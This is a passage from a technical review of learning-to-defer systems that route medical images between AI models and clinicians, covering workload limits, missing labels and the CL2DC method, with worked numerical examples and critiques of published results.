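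In this dataset, a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Women usually have a biopsy because a radiologist found something suspicious, so most cancers that the radiologists overlooked would be missing from the count. That probably explains most of the gap between their sensitivity here and the 50.0% at the community centre. It also means the model could hardly show any advantage in finding cancers.

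### Tuberculosis: five products, two without a benefit

Clinics that screen for tuberculosis often use a chest X-ray to decide who needs a sputum test called Xpert, which is more accurate but costs more. Dvijotham and colleagues used records of 23,954 people from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Five commercial products had scored every X-ray, and everyone had taken an Xpert test, whose result served as the correct answer. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, had evaluated five such products for this kind of triage. Dvijotham and colleagues trained the gates on half of the records and tested them on the other half.

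The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. All five products did better.

| Product | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

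Dvijotham and colleagues count the first three products as improved, although the radiologists were less accurate overall than those products. The paper reports no benefit for products 4 and 5. Specificity also rose for those two, but sensitivity fell by a point or more, and a clinic can trade sensitivity for specificity in a similar way without a radiologist by raising the product's cut-off.

The three successes took a lot of radiologists' time. Product 1 needed about 345 readings per 1,000 people. Its gain of 2.7 percentage points in specificity avoids at most 27 unnecessary tests per 1,000 people, so each avoided test takes at least 13 readings. The figure is about 16 for product 2 and about 5 for product 3. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of a reading and an Xpert test, which the gate doesn't take into account.

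To find out why products 4 and 5 gained nothing, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer up to ten separate ranges of scores, so it could follow almost any pattern. No rule that uses only the score could do much better on those cases. For products 4 and 5, even this version's performance was very close to the product's own, so more training data or a better smoothing method would not have helped.

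A score-only gate can fail like this even when radiologists correct some of a product's errors. Suppose 100 X-rays have the same score, and the product is right on 80 of them and the radiologists on 70, including 15 that the product gets wrong. Choosing the better answer for each X-ray would give 95 correct answers, but the gate has to send all 100 to either the product or the radiologists, so it can't get more than 80. A gate that also used the images might find some of those 15, so the test doesn't prove that radiologists couldn't have improved the results.

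A clinic could run the same test on its own records before it adopts a deferral rule. A limit close to the model's own performance is good evidence against deferral based on the score. A higher limit is less informative, because a rule trained on the test answers will also fit chance patterns that won't recur.

### Replayed readings and an unplanned workload

All of these results come from old records. When CoDoC "deferred" a mammogram, the researchers looked up what a radiologist had written years earlier. Those radiologists didn't know that a model had deferred the case, and, as with the lymph-node slides, radiologists might read such cases differently in real use. Another complication is that the second reader in the British records had access to the first reader's opinion.

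Old records are also incomplete where the model and the clinicians disagreed. If only the model would have flagged a woman, nobody recalled her at the time, and any cancer she had appears in the data only if someone found it later. The 39 months of follow-up in the British data reduce this problem, but the 120 days in the New York data do not.

Neither system has a set budget for deferrals. Leibig and colleagues chose cut-offs for accuracy, and these determined the workload. With the main cut-offs, the model correctly cleared 60.7% of examinations at the sites that supplied its training data and 63.0% at the two new ones. CoDoC defers whenever the advantage is above zero, so its workload depends on θ, λ and the patients. Dvijotham and colleagues mention that their method can include a penalty or limit on deferrals, but leave the right balance between accuracy and clinicians' time to further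 research.

For the 25,856 women in the British test, double reading takes about 54,000 readings. CoDoC needs about 18,000 when it defers to double reading, and about 8,800 or 3,900 when it defers to the first reader. A service with time for 12,000 readings would have to leave about 3,200 unused or exceed its limit by about 6,000. To use exactly 12,000, it could rank the score ranges by advantage per reading, as in the example of the thousand images.

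## Colon pathology: workload limits for each reader and for the model

A service with time for 12,000 readings still has to decide who will do them. If one reader is the most accurate on nearly every kind of case, a gate that only maximises accuracy will send that reader nearly everything it defers. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen and colleagues limit each reader's share of the work as well as the model's. Their main medical test uses Chaoyang, the set of colon-slide patches that three pathologists labelled as normal, serrated, adenoma or cancer. Serrated growths and adenomas can become cancerous.

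The researchers cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. They add that where salaries are fixed, the most accurate readers would do more work for the same pay. Setting a price for each reader is a poor remedy, because colleagues on similar salaries have no obvious difference in price. In a test on everyday photographs, a penalty for missing a target coverage had the same fault as a price per reading. Coverage jumped between zero and 100%, and the researchers found no penalty weight that gave the 20% they wanted.

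A second problem is that standard methods require every reader's label on every training image, which few hospitals have. In the chest X-ray set that the researchers used, 22 radiologists had each labelled only some of the images. In MiceBone, a set of microscope images of mouse bone, only 8 of 79 annotators had labelled every image. DeSalvo and colleagues choose which labels to collect, whereas Nguyen and colleagues work with the labels that already exist.

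### Estimating the missing labels

The system is a mixture of several readers and the model. For each image x, the gate gives every option m (a reader or the model) a probability g_m(x), and the probabilities add up to one. The system picks one option and adopts its answer. During training, a separate network for each reader predicts the label that reader would give.

The training records lack some of the readers' labels and do not show which option the system should have picked. The expectation-maximisation algorithm treats both as hidden variables. It estimates them with the current networks, retrains the networks as if the estimates were correct, and repeats both steps.

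In the expectation step, the algorithm uses the correct label y to update the gate's probabilities:

q_m = g_m(x) × p_m / (sum of g_k(x) × p_k over all options k).

Here p_m is the probability that option m's answer is y. If a reader labelled the image, p_m is close to 1 for a correct label and close to 0 for a wrong one. For the model, and for readers who didn't label the image, p_m is the probability their network assigns to y.

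Suppose a patch shows an adenoma. Reader A labelled it correctly, and reader B never saw it.

| | Model | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's probability, g | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability of answering "adenoma", p | 20% | about 100% | 60% |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Updated probability, q | 19% | 58% | 23% |

A simpler method would leave out reader B on this patch, giving 75% to reader A and 25% to the model. The gate would then learn not to send such images to B only because B had not labelled them.

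The algorithm also estimates what B would have answered. It starts from the prediction of B's network and shifts it towards the correct label, more strongly if B has a high q. The two estimates depend on each other, so the algorithm updates them in turn ten times. A drawback of the shift is that, if the gate already favours a reader, the algorithm tends to fill in that reader's missing answers as correct.

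In the maximisation step, training adjusts the networks to maximise the sum, over all images, of

Σ q_m ln g_m(x) + Σ ln f_m(given label) + Σ r_m(c) ln f_m(c),

where f_m(c) is the probability that reader m's network gives to label c, and r_m(c) is the estimated probability that reader m would have given that label. The first term moves the gate towards the updated probabilities, here from 50%, 30% and 20% towards 19%, 58% and 23%. The second trains the readers' networks on the labels they gave, and the third on the estimates of the missing ones. The model itself trains on the correct label of every image, so it doesn't specialise in the images it will keep. After training, the system needs only the gate and the model.

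### Changing the assignments as little as possible

The workload limits apply between the two steps. For each option, the hospital sets a lower limit l_m and an upper limit u_m on its average share:

l_m ≤ average of q̃_m over the images ≤ u_m.

The algorithm replaces the probabilities q with new ones, q̃, that meet these limits and stay as close as possible to the old ones. It measures closeness by the KL divergence, which for one image is the sum of q̃_m ln(q̃_m/q_m). This is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The solution has a simple form:

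q̃_m is proportional to q_m × w_m,

where the weight w_m is the same on every image. It is below 1 for an option held down by its upper limit, above 1 for one held up by its lower limit, and exactly 1 for an option that neither limit affects.

For example, suppose there are two images and two readers. Each reader's share must average 30%, and the model has no separate limit.

| | Model | Reader A | Reader B |
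|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 before | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Image 2 before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average before | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Weight | 1 | 0.55 | 2.86 |
| Image 1 after | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| Image 2 after | 57% | 16% | 27% |
| Average after | 40% | 30% | 30% |

On image 1, multiplying the old probabilities by the weights gives 0.20, 0.385 and 0.286. Dividing each product by their total, 0.871, gives the new probabilities. Reader A loses work overall but remains the most likely choice for image 1, where A's advantage was largest.

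Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the most accurate division of work under fixed shares also needs only one number per reader. Each case should go to the option with the highest value of

probability of being right − λ_m,

where λ_m is a price for using option m's limited time. Suppose reader A is right on 98% of serrated growths and 97% of adenomas, and reader B on 90% and 95%. Without limits, A would get everything. With a price of 5 percentage points on A, the serrated growths still go to A but the adenomas go to B, because B is almost as good at those. The weights used by Nguyen and colleagues work similarly, but they minimise the change in probabilities instead of the number of errors, so this proof doesn't show that they give the most accurate division.

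A penalty in the training loss can serve the same purpose. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, penalizes the total amount by which each reader's average share exceeds its upper limit or falls below its lower one. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, whereas the reweighting meets the limits in every training batch.

Those batches have to be reasonably large. In a batch of 20 with four equal shares, each option gets an average of five images, even if ten of the 20 suit the same reader. On Chaoyang, with 30% of the labels missing, average accuracy was 87.6% with batches of 20, 90.1% with 50 and 90.5% with 100.

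### Accuracy with missing labels

Nguyen and colleagues randomly removed some of each reader's training labels and compared three approaches. The first skips readers who didn't label an image. The second trains a network for each reader to fill in the missing labels, then trains the gate as if those labels were real. The third is their own method. They measured each by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUACC), which is the system's average accuracy over coverage levels from 0 to 100%. For the second approach, the table shows the better of two versions.

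| Images and readers | Labels missing | Skip absent readers | Fill in labels first | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, 2 readers | 30% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| | 50% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| | 70% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Chaoyang, 3 readers | 50% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Chest X-rays, 1 reader | 20% | 91.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| MiceBone, 8 readers | 30% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
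| | 50% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| | 70% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

The new method did best in every row. The chest X-ray result is the weakest evidence because the researchers used only the radiologist with the most labels, who was 99% accurate, so the gate could not choose between readers. The test set had only about 470 images, so a lead of 1.1 points is a difference of about five images.

With complete labels, the three approaches become the same algorithm, which scored 89.5% on Chaoyang with two readers and 79.6% on MiceBone. On both datasets, the new method did better with some labels missing than with all of them. On MiceBone, even the approach that skips readers whose labels are missing improved as more labels were missing.

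Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to readers whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete labels, a gate without workload limits would favor the MiceBone annotator with the highest training accuracy, 86.6%, who was right on only 84.5% of the test images. With 70% of the labels missing, another annotator happened to look best and was right on 85.3% of the test images.

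This explains only a small part of the improvement. Replacing one annotator with the other would add 0.8 points if the system deferred every image, and about 0.4 points on average over all levels of coverage, but the simplest approach improved by 1.7 points. The four best annotators were within 0.3 points of one another in training, so the gate had little basis for choosing among them. Missing labels may have helped by preventing the gate from relying too heavily on one annotator. Equal workloads also raised overall accuracy on MiceBone, which fits this explanation.

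In practice, labels rarely go missing at random. If a department routinely gives its hardest slides to a senior pathologist, that pathologist will have labelled mostly difficult images and a junior colleague mostly easy ones. The networks would then have to predict the junior pathologist's answers on images unlike those they had labelled, which the experiments didn't test.

As in the earlier test on Chaoyang, the results also overstate the pathologists' accuracy, because the correct label was their own majority vote. The results overstate the accuracy of MiceBone's eight annotators for the same reason.

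### The cost of equal workloads

To test the workload limits, the researchers removed half of each pathologist's training labels on Chaoyang and fixed a target coverage. They compared a version of the system that could divide the deferred images freely with one that had to divide them equally. The table shows the share of test images that went to each pathologist and to the model, with their individual accuracy in the headings.

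| Target coverage and division | Reader 1 (91%) | Reader 2 (87%) | Reader 3 (99%) | Model (82%) | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, free | 31.3% | 14.9% | not used | 53.8% | 90.13% |
| 50%, equal | 24.9% | 20.4% | not used | 54.7% | 89.69% |
| 25%, free | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| 25%, equal | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

The accuracy loss on Chaoyang is 0.44 percentage points at 50% coverage and 1.07 at 25%, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as less than 1 percent. The loss at 25% coverage raises the error rate by about two fifths, from 2.58% to 3.65%, and adds roughly 23 errors on the 2,139 test images. In return, the best pathologist reads about 565 images instead of 990.

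Under equal workloads, the gate still improved accuracy by matching images to readers. It added more than 6 points to the roughly 90% that random assignment in the same proportions would give.

At 25% coverage, where every option should have received a quarter of the images, the actual shares were close to the requested ones. At 50% coverage, the second pathologist got 20.4% instead of 25%, and the model got 54.7% instead of 50%. The model classified about 100 more images than requested, too many to be explained by chance in the selection of test images. The limits apply to probabilities that the algorithm computes using the correct label, but the gate only approximates these probabilities from the image. A department with a strict limit would still need to monitor the actual workload.

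AlphaGalileo's press release about the research, *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, describes high accuracy and balanced workloads with 70% of labels missing. In the published workload comparison on Chaoyang, 50% of labels were missing.

### Readers who tire

None of these experiments measured fatigue. The pathologists had labelled the images beforehand, so their accuracy was the same however many images the gate sent them. The results therefore include the accuracy lost by equalising workloads but not any accuracy gained by reducing fatigue. At 25% coverage, the free division would lose its advantage if the extra work lowered the third pathologist's accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points.

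A drop of that size is plausible. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. However, that study compared times of day, not workloads.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reader whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled. The gate has to take later images into account, because deferring one now makes the reader less reliable on those that follow. It also has lower and upper limits on the reader's total workload. On Chaoyang and MiceBone, the method was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage. But the fatigue was simulated, and it was so severe that methods assuming constant reader accuracy were bound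 to do poorly. The simulated Chaoyang pathologist peaks at 90% to 100% accuracy within the first ten readings, then declines towards 60% to 70%, with half of the decline complete after 25 to 50 readings.

Mou and colleagues let the gate use the time of day and the reader's recent record. They tested this on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. The decline was based on a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated. The system's AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with a separate deferral rule for each period of the day, and to 0.836 with a network that also tracked whether recent answers were right. When readers tire on a regular schedule, the time alone may be enough. A reader's recent record matters more on an unusual day, but a hospital often learns too late whether an answer was right. If the gate stops deferring to a tired reader, there are also no new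 answers to show that the reader has recovered.

### Assigning a day's cases together

Staffing changes faster than a hospital can retrain a gate, but Nguyen and colleagues fix the workload shares during training, so their method has no direct way to handle a pathologist's day off. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) allows the set of available readers to change from case to case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) instead let a manager enter each reader's capacity for every batch of cases, such as a day's work, though they built their system, DeCCaF, for reviewing possible fraud.

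DeCCaF trains one model to classify cases and another to estimate how likely each reader is to be right. The second model covers the whole team and takes the reader's identity as an input, so it needs only one reader's answer per training case. Nguyen and colleagues train a separate network for each reader. With MiceBone's eight annotators, training took 12.8 GPU hours, compared with 4.4 for the approach that skips absent readers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar readers or using one network that takes a description of the reader as an input.

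For each batch, an optimisation program then chooses the assignments that maximise

Σ P(option a is right on case i) × A(i, a),

where A(i, a) is 1 if case i goes to option a and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one option, and no reader gets more cases than their capacity allows.

Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct answers than assigning them one at a time. Suppose two readers each have time for one case. Reader A has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, and reader B has 90% and 70%. If case 1 arrives first and goes to A, B has to take case 2, and the expected number of correct answers is 1.65. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises it to 1.80.

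Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. They varied the number of alerts and the weight given to false alarms relative to missed fraud, and found that weighted errors fell by 8.4% on average. DeCCaF clearly beat a method that sent each case to the best analyst with time left in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. But in the two scenarios that gave false alarms the least weight, its estimates ranked the analysts' chances of being right no better than guessing. The test involved no clinicians or medical images, so it supports the scheduling method more than its use in pathology.

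Waiting for a full batch delays results. Wu and colleagues also describe a method that assigns each case as it arrives and keeps a running balance of each reader's workload. For a reader with a 25% share, the balance rises by 0.75 when the reader gets a case and falls by 0.25 when someone else does, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of this balance from the reader's estimated accuracy, so a reader who has recently had more than their share of cases is less likely to get the next one. In a test on bank marketing data, batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than immediate assignment. Very large batches did worse because the system had to wait longer to learn from the outcomes.

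All these limits are set by the number of cases, regardless of how much effort each case takes. A pathologist limited to a quarter of the images could still get the hardest quarter, and an accurate gate would tend to send those to the best pathologist. Alves and colleagues warn that this could make a highly skilled reader look worse in performance reviews than colleagues with easier cases. They propose periodically giving every reader a random sample of cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining the system.

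## One gate for all three routes, with a minimum share for the model

The system by Nguyen and colleagues limits each reader's share of the work but never merges two answers. LECODU, by Zhang and colleagues, can merge answers but draws its readers at random. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* presents CL2DC (Coverage-constrained Learning to Defer and Complement with Specific Experts), which has neither restriction. CL2DC can leave a case to the model, defer it to a particular reader, or merge that reader's answer with the model's. Its training also aims to leave the model a minimum share of the cases. Zhang and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

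### Seven routes for three readers

CL2DC consists of three networks: the model, the gate and a merging network. The gate receives only the image and gives each possible route a probability. With M readers there are 2M + 1 routes:

- the model alone
- deferral to one of the M readers
- a combination of the model's answer with that of one of the M readers.

Three pathologists therefore give seven routes. The merging network receives the model's probabilities, the chosen pathologist's answer and that pathologist's identity, so it can learn that one pathologist's diagnosis of "adenoma" is more reliable than another's.

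In use, the system takes the route with the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five galaxy photographs, two simulated readers and a gate trained for 40% coverage. The task was to tell smooth galaxies from those with a disk or other features. The table codes the two labels as 0 and 1.

| Image | Model | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Gate's output for the model alone | Gate's largest other output | Final answer | Correct answer |
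|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.59, combine with reader 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.79, combine with reader 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94, defer to reader 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98, defer to reader 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20, combine with reader 2 | 1 | 1 |

On image 1, combining with reader 2 has the highest probability, so the system asks reader 2, who answers 0. The model's own answer is 1, but the merging network outputs 0, which is correct. Reader 1, who would have answered 1, is not asked. On image 5, both readers would have been wrong, and the gate leaves the image to the model. All five examples end with the right answer, so they illustrate the routes but don't show how often the gate chooses well.

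### A loss for every route

For each image, training minimises

Σ g_k(x) × loss_k,

where g_k(x) is the gate's probability for route k, and loss_k is −ln of the probability that this route gives to the training label. A reader supplies one label without probabilities. Their loss is therefore zero if the label matches and, taken literally, infinite if it doesn't. A working program has to cap it, and the cap determines how much a reader's error counts compared with the model's.

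Suppose that on image 1 the model gives the correct label 30% and the merging network gives it 90%. The losses are then 1.204 for the model alone, 0.105 for combining with reader 2 and zero for deferring to reader 2. The gate gives deferral to reader 2 a probability of 0.01, so the weighted loss is

0.40 × 1.204 + 0.59 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.54.

If the gate uses softmax, a training step changes each route's score by the route's probability times the difference between 0.54 and the route's loss. That gives −0.26 for the model alone, +0.26 for combining and +0.005 for deferring. Deferral has the lowest loss, but its score barely moves because its probability is small. A route that has a small probability early in training can therefore keep a small probability.

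The weights also scale the model's own loss on each image by the probability that the model will decide that image alone, so it specialises in the images it is likely to decide alone, as in the joint training by Wilder and colleagues.

### Why the limit is a minimum

As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues expect a gate without a constraint to leave the model almost nothing, because they assume that clinicians are usually more accurate. They therefore require

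average of g_model(x) ≥ ε,

where ε is the target coverage.

The assumption holds only partly in the paper's own data. On Chaoyang, a set of colon-slide patches, the model was right on 72.7% of test images and the three pathologists on 88% to 99%. On chest X-rays, the model scored 85.4%, higher than one of the three readers, who scored 80%. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, the model scored 73.4%, higher than every simulated reader. Each simulated reader was always right on about a third of the object groups and wrong half the time on the rest, for an average of about 66%.

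A minimum share for the model can still be necessary even when the model is better on average than the clinician. The loss doesn't account for the reader's time, so the gate can choose a route that involves a reader even if that route is only slightly better for a given image. In the example of the thousand images, combining was the best route for group A, although the model made fewer errors there than the clinician.

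The constraint sets only a minimum for coverage, so if the model is the best route for most images, coverage can rise far above the target without a penalty. A hospital that wanted clinicians to see at least a fifth of its images, for instance to notice when the model starts to fail, would also need an upper limit on coverage.

### A penalty with a growing weight

To impose the minimum, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

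β × max(0, ε − average of g_model)².

If the target is 40%, the penalty is 0.01β at an average of 30%, 0.04β at an average of 20%, and zero once the average reaches the target.

The penalty discourages sending images to readers, and its slope is 2β times the shortfall. With β = 5 and a shortfall of 10 percentage points, moving an image from a reader to the model improves the training objective unless it raises the loss by more than 1. Training settles where the slope equals the reduction in loss from the last reading, which leaves a small shortfall. A larger β enforces the target more strictly. If the last reading lowers the loss by 0.5, the shortfall is 2.5 points at β = 10 and 0.25 points at β = 100.

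The weight starts at β₁ = 1 and follows the rule

β_(k+1) = λ(β_k + k),

where k counts the training iterations and λ is a setting. The table works this out for the four values of λ that the researchers tried. The last column assumes one update in each of the 200 passes through the training data.

| λ | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | β₄ | β₅ | β₂₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 19,901 |
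| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.13 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 22.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 10.5 |

The preprint states that the weight rises at every iteration, which is wrong for three of these four settings. The first update always sets the weight to 2λ, so it stays at 1 if λ is 0.5 and falls if λ is smaller. After that it rises every time, but with λ = 0.05 it takes 20 updates to get back above 1. The drop probably does little harm, because the researchers want training to focus on accuracy first and coverage later.

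The choice of λ matters more. On CIFAR-100, λ = 1 gave notably low accuracy at low coverage, and smaller values improved accuracy at almost every level. The table suggests that the penalty may become too strong. At a weight of 19,901, a shortfall of one percentage point creates a marginal penalty of almost 400 per image, while ordinary losses are around 1. If training computes the average on batches of 256 images, chance dips below the target could outweigh the rest of the loss. The weight also grows on a fixed schedule, whereas the multiplier in Zhan's glaucoma system rises only while deferrals exceed their cap.

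The squared penalty predates CL2DC, although Zhang and colleagues call their constraint innovative. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) used the penalty in *SelectiveNet*, with a fixed weight of 32, to train a network that can withhold its answer. CL2DC adds the growing weight and applies the penalty to a gate with several human routes.

### Average coverage and actual coverage

As in Zhan's glaucoma system, training constrains an average probability, but in use the system sends each case down its most probable route. Coverage in use can therefore differ widely from the average constrained in training, as these invented cases with three readers show.

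| Gate's output for the model alone | Average output | Cases the model actually decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every case | 60% | 100% |
| 0.4 on every case, with 0.6 for one other route | 40% | 0% |
| 0.2 on every case, with the rest spread evenly over the other six routes | 20% | 100% |
| 1 on 60% of cases and 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, a department that had planned for 40% coverage would have to read every case.

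An ideal gate would almost eliminate the problem. The loss is a weighted sum, so for any given average coverage it is lowest when the gate puts all its weight on one route for each image, except for images exactly on the borderline. Average and actual coverage then match, as in the last row.

Trained gates are less decisive. In the five galaxy examples, the gate's outputs for the model alone average 29%, but the model alone decides only one of the five images. Zhang and colleagues observe that when the gate chooses to combine, its output for the model alone also tends to be high, which they interpret as partial trust in the model. These images count toward the average even though a reader has to look at them, so actual coverage may well be lower than the target.

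To check the constraint, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gate's outputs on the galaxy test images, and the averages matched the targets. They do not report the share of images for which the gate's output for the model was the largest, which a hospital needs to plan its staffing. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) constrains average outputs in the same way, then rounds each output to 0 or 1 when the gate is in use.

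SelectiveNet gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Its penalty also applies to an average output, but in use it answers whenever the output for an image exceeds 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured actual coverage of 77.3% for a target of 70%, 82.6% for 80% and 91.0% for 95%. The average miss was 3.6 points, part of which may come from differences between training and test images. They corrected the miss after training by using unlabelled images to set a new cut-off.

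CL2DC could apply the same correction by using past images to choose a cut-off for the model-alone output. It would then send each image below the cut-off to the best of the human routes. The networks would still have been trained for roughly the right division of work.

### Results on seven tests

Zhang and colleagues trained each method separately for minimum coverages of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and added their constraint to the rival methods. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUACC), averaged over three training runs. The two rivals shown are LECODU and a method that can defer to any chosen reader but never combines answers. The first four tests used answers from real people, and the other three used simulated readers.

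| Images and readers | Readers' accuracy | Model alone | Deferral to a chosen reader | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, 2 readers | 88% and 91% | 72.7% | 83.02% | 82.89% | 84.79% |
| Chaoyang, 3 readers | 88% to 99% | 72.7% | 87.93% | 85.71% | 88.91% |
| Chest X-rays (airspace opacity), 3 readers | 80% to 94% | 85.4% | 90.14% | 88.19% | 91.53% |
| MiceBone, 8 readers | 84% to 86% | 78.1% | 82.31% | 82.47% | 85.27% |
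| Skin lesions, 2 readers | about 90% | 78.1% | 89.55% | 90.15% | 91.49% |
| Galaxies, 2 readers | about 90% | 85.2% | 92.38% | 92.67% | 93.57% |
| CIFAR-100, 3 readers | about 66% | 73.4% | 78.84% | 81.17% | 88.88% |

CL2DC came first in every test. Its largest lead, almost 8 points on CIFAR-100, comes from a test that suits it unusually well. The three simulated readers are each perfect on a different group of objects and together cover all of them, so a gate that recognises the object can always select a correct reader. Adding a third reader to two raised accuracy sharply, but adding more, up to 50 in total, made little difference.

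The Chaoyang results show the value of knowing who the readers are. With two pathologists of similar accuracy, LECODU and the deferral method had almost the same accuracy. Adding the third pathologist, who had 99% accuracy, raised the deferral method's accuracy by 4.9 points and LECODU's by only 2.8, since LECODU can't choose that pathologist. CL2DC's lead over the best rival shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, probably because a model can add little to a reader who is almost always right.

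The uncertainty about actual coverage affects these small leads. With three Chaoyang readers, the model alone is about 26 points less accurate than the best pathologist alone. Plotting a curve at coverages 4 points too high would therefore add about 1 point of AUACC, as much as CL2DC's lead. The rivals had the same constraint, so this could explain the lead only if their actual coverage missed the target by a different amount than CL2DC's. On the chest X-rays, the accuracy range is much smaller, so it would take a coverage error of about 16 points to produce the lead of 1.4.

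AUACC values from different papers are not comparable either. Nguyen and colleagues reported 89.5% on Chaoyang with two readers and complete labels, compared with 84.79% for CL2DC. But their model alone classified 82% of test images correctly, while CL2DC's classified only 72.7% correctly. Zhang and colleagues had re-split the data for CL2DC so that patches from one slide never appeared in both the training and test sets, and so that the test set included patches on which the pathologists disagreed. Both changes make the test more realistic and probably harder.

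The researchers also note that CL2DC needs roughly equal numbers of images in each class, because otherwise it may overfit to the common classes. They chose airspace opacity from four chest findings because almost half of the X-rays showed it. In breast screening, the classes would be far less balanced, since fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer.

### Does combining beat deferring?

To separate the two human routes, Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn.

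| Version | Galaxies | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 93.57% | 85.27% |
| Without deferral | 92.80% | 84.45% |
| Without combination | 92.37% | 84.05% |

Performance fell by about 1.2 points without the combination route and by about 0.8 points without the deferral route. The second result is more surprising, because a perfect merging network would make a separate deferral route redundant. This drop suggests that a poor model answer sometimes spoils a good human one when the trained network merges them.

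On MiceBone, the version that could only defer beat the one that could only combine at high coverage, when the model handled more than 60% of images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system may have combined its answer with a weak annotator's. This does not fully explain the result, because all eight annotators were more accurate than the model and within about 2 points of one another. Another possible reason is that at high coverage people see only the images the model handles worst, where its answer is least worth including, as in group C of the thousand images.

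In the galaxy test, by contrast, combination did better than deferral at high coverage. The simulated readers made random mistakes at a fixed rate for each type of galaxy, so an image that misled the model was no more likely to mislead them. Combining works best when errors are independent like this, but the real MiceBone annotators may share some errors with the model.

In theory, each route has a different weakness. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best merging rule generally loses some of the clinician's knowledge when it receives only a label. A pathologist who is 95% sure of an adenoma and one who is 55% sure both answer "adenoma", and the merging network cannot tell them apart. The network keeps the model's information because it receives all of the model's probabilities. Deferral leaves the chosen answer intact but depends on the gate's accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues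 also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for merging the confidence scores of calibrated predictors can guarantee a result at least as good as the worst predictor's.

Combining human and model answers can also weaken the model that works alone. Pugnana and colleagues tested a version of Learning to Ask that trains the merging network first and the model and gate afterwards. On artificial data, the merged answer was about 20% more accurate than the simulated expert. The system relied on this answer so heavily that the model without human input underfitted, and at coverage of 70% or more the whole system did worse than simple deferral. On chest X-rays, adding a penalty of 0.2 per question during training raised accuracy at 90% coverage by about 16%. CL2DC's minimum coverage may protect the model in a similar way, since it forces training to keep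 improving the model on a share of the images.

### Labels made from the readers' own answers

All these losses need a training label, and for Chaoyang nobody knows the true one. Like LECODU, CL2DC uses consensus labels from an algorithm that Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) presented in *CROWDLAB*. It starts with the readers' majority vote and trains a classifier on those labels. It then averages the classifier's probabilities with the readers' answers, giving more weight to readers who agree more often with the others:

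weight of reader = 1 − (rate of disagreement with other readers) / (error rate of always guessing the commonest label).

The classifier's weight is calculated the same way from its error rate against the majority vote, then multiplied by the square root of the average number of readers per image.

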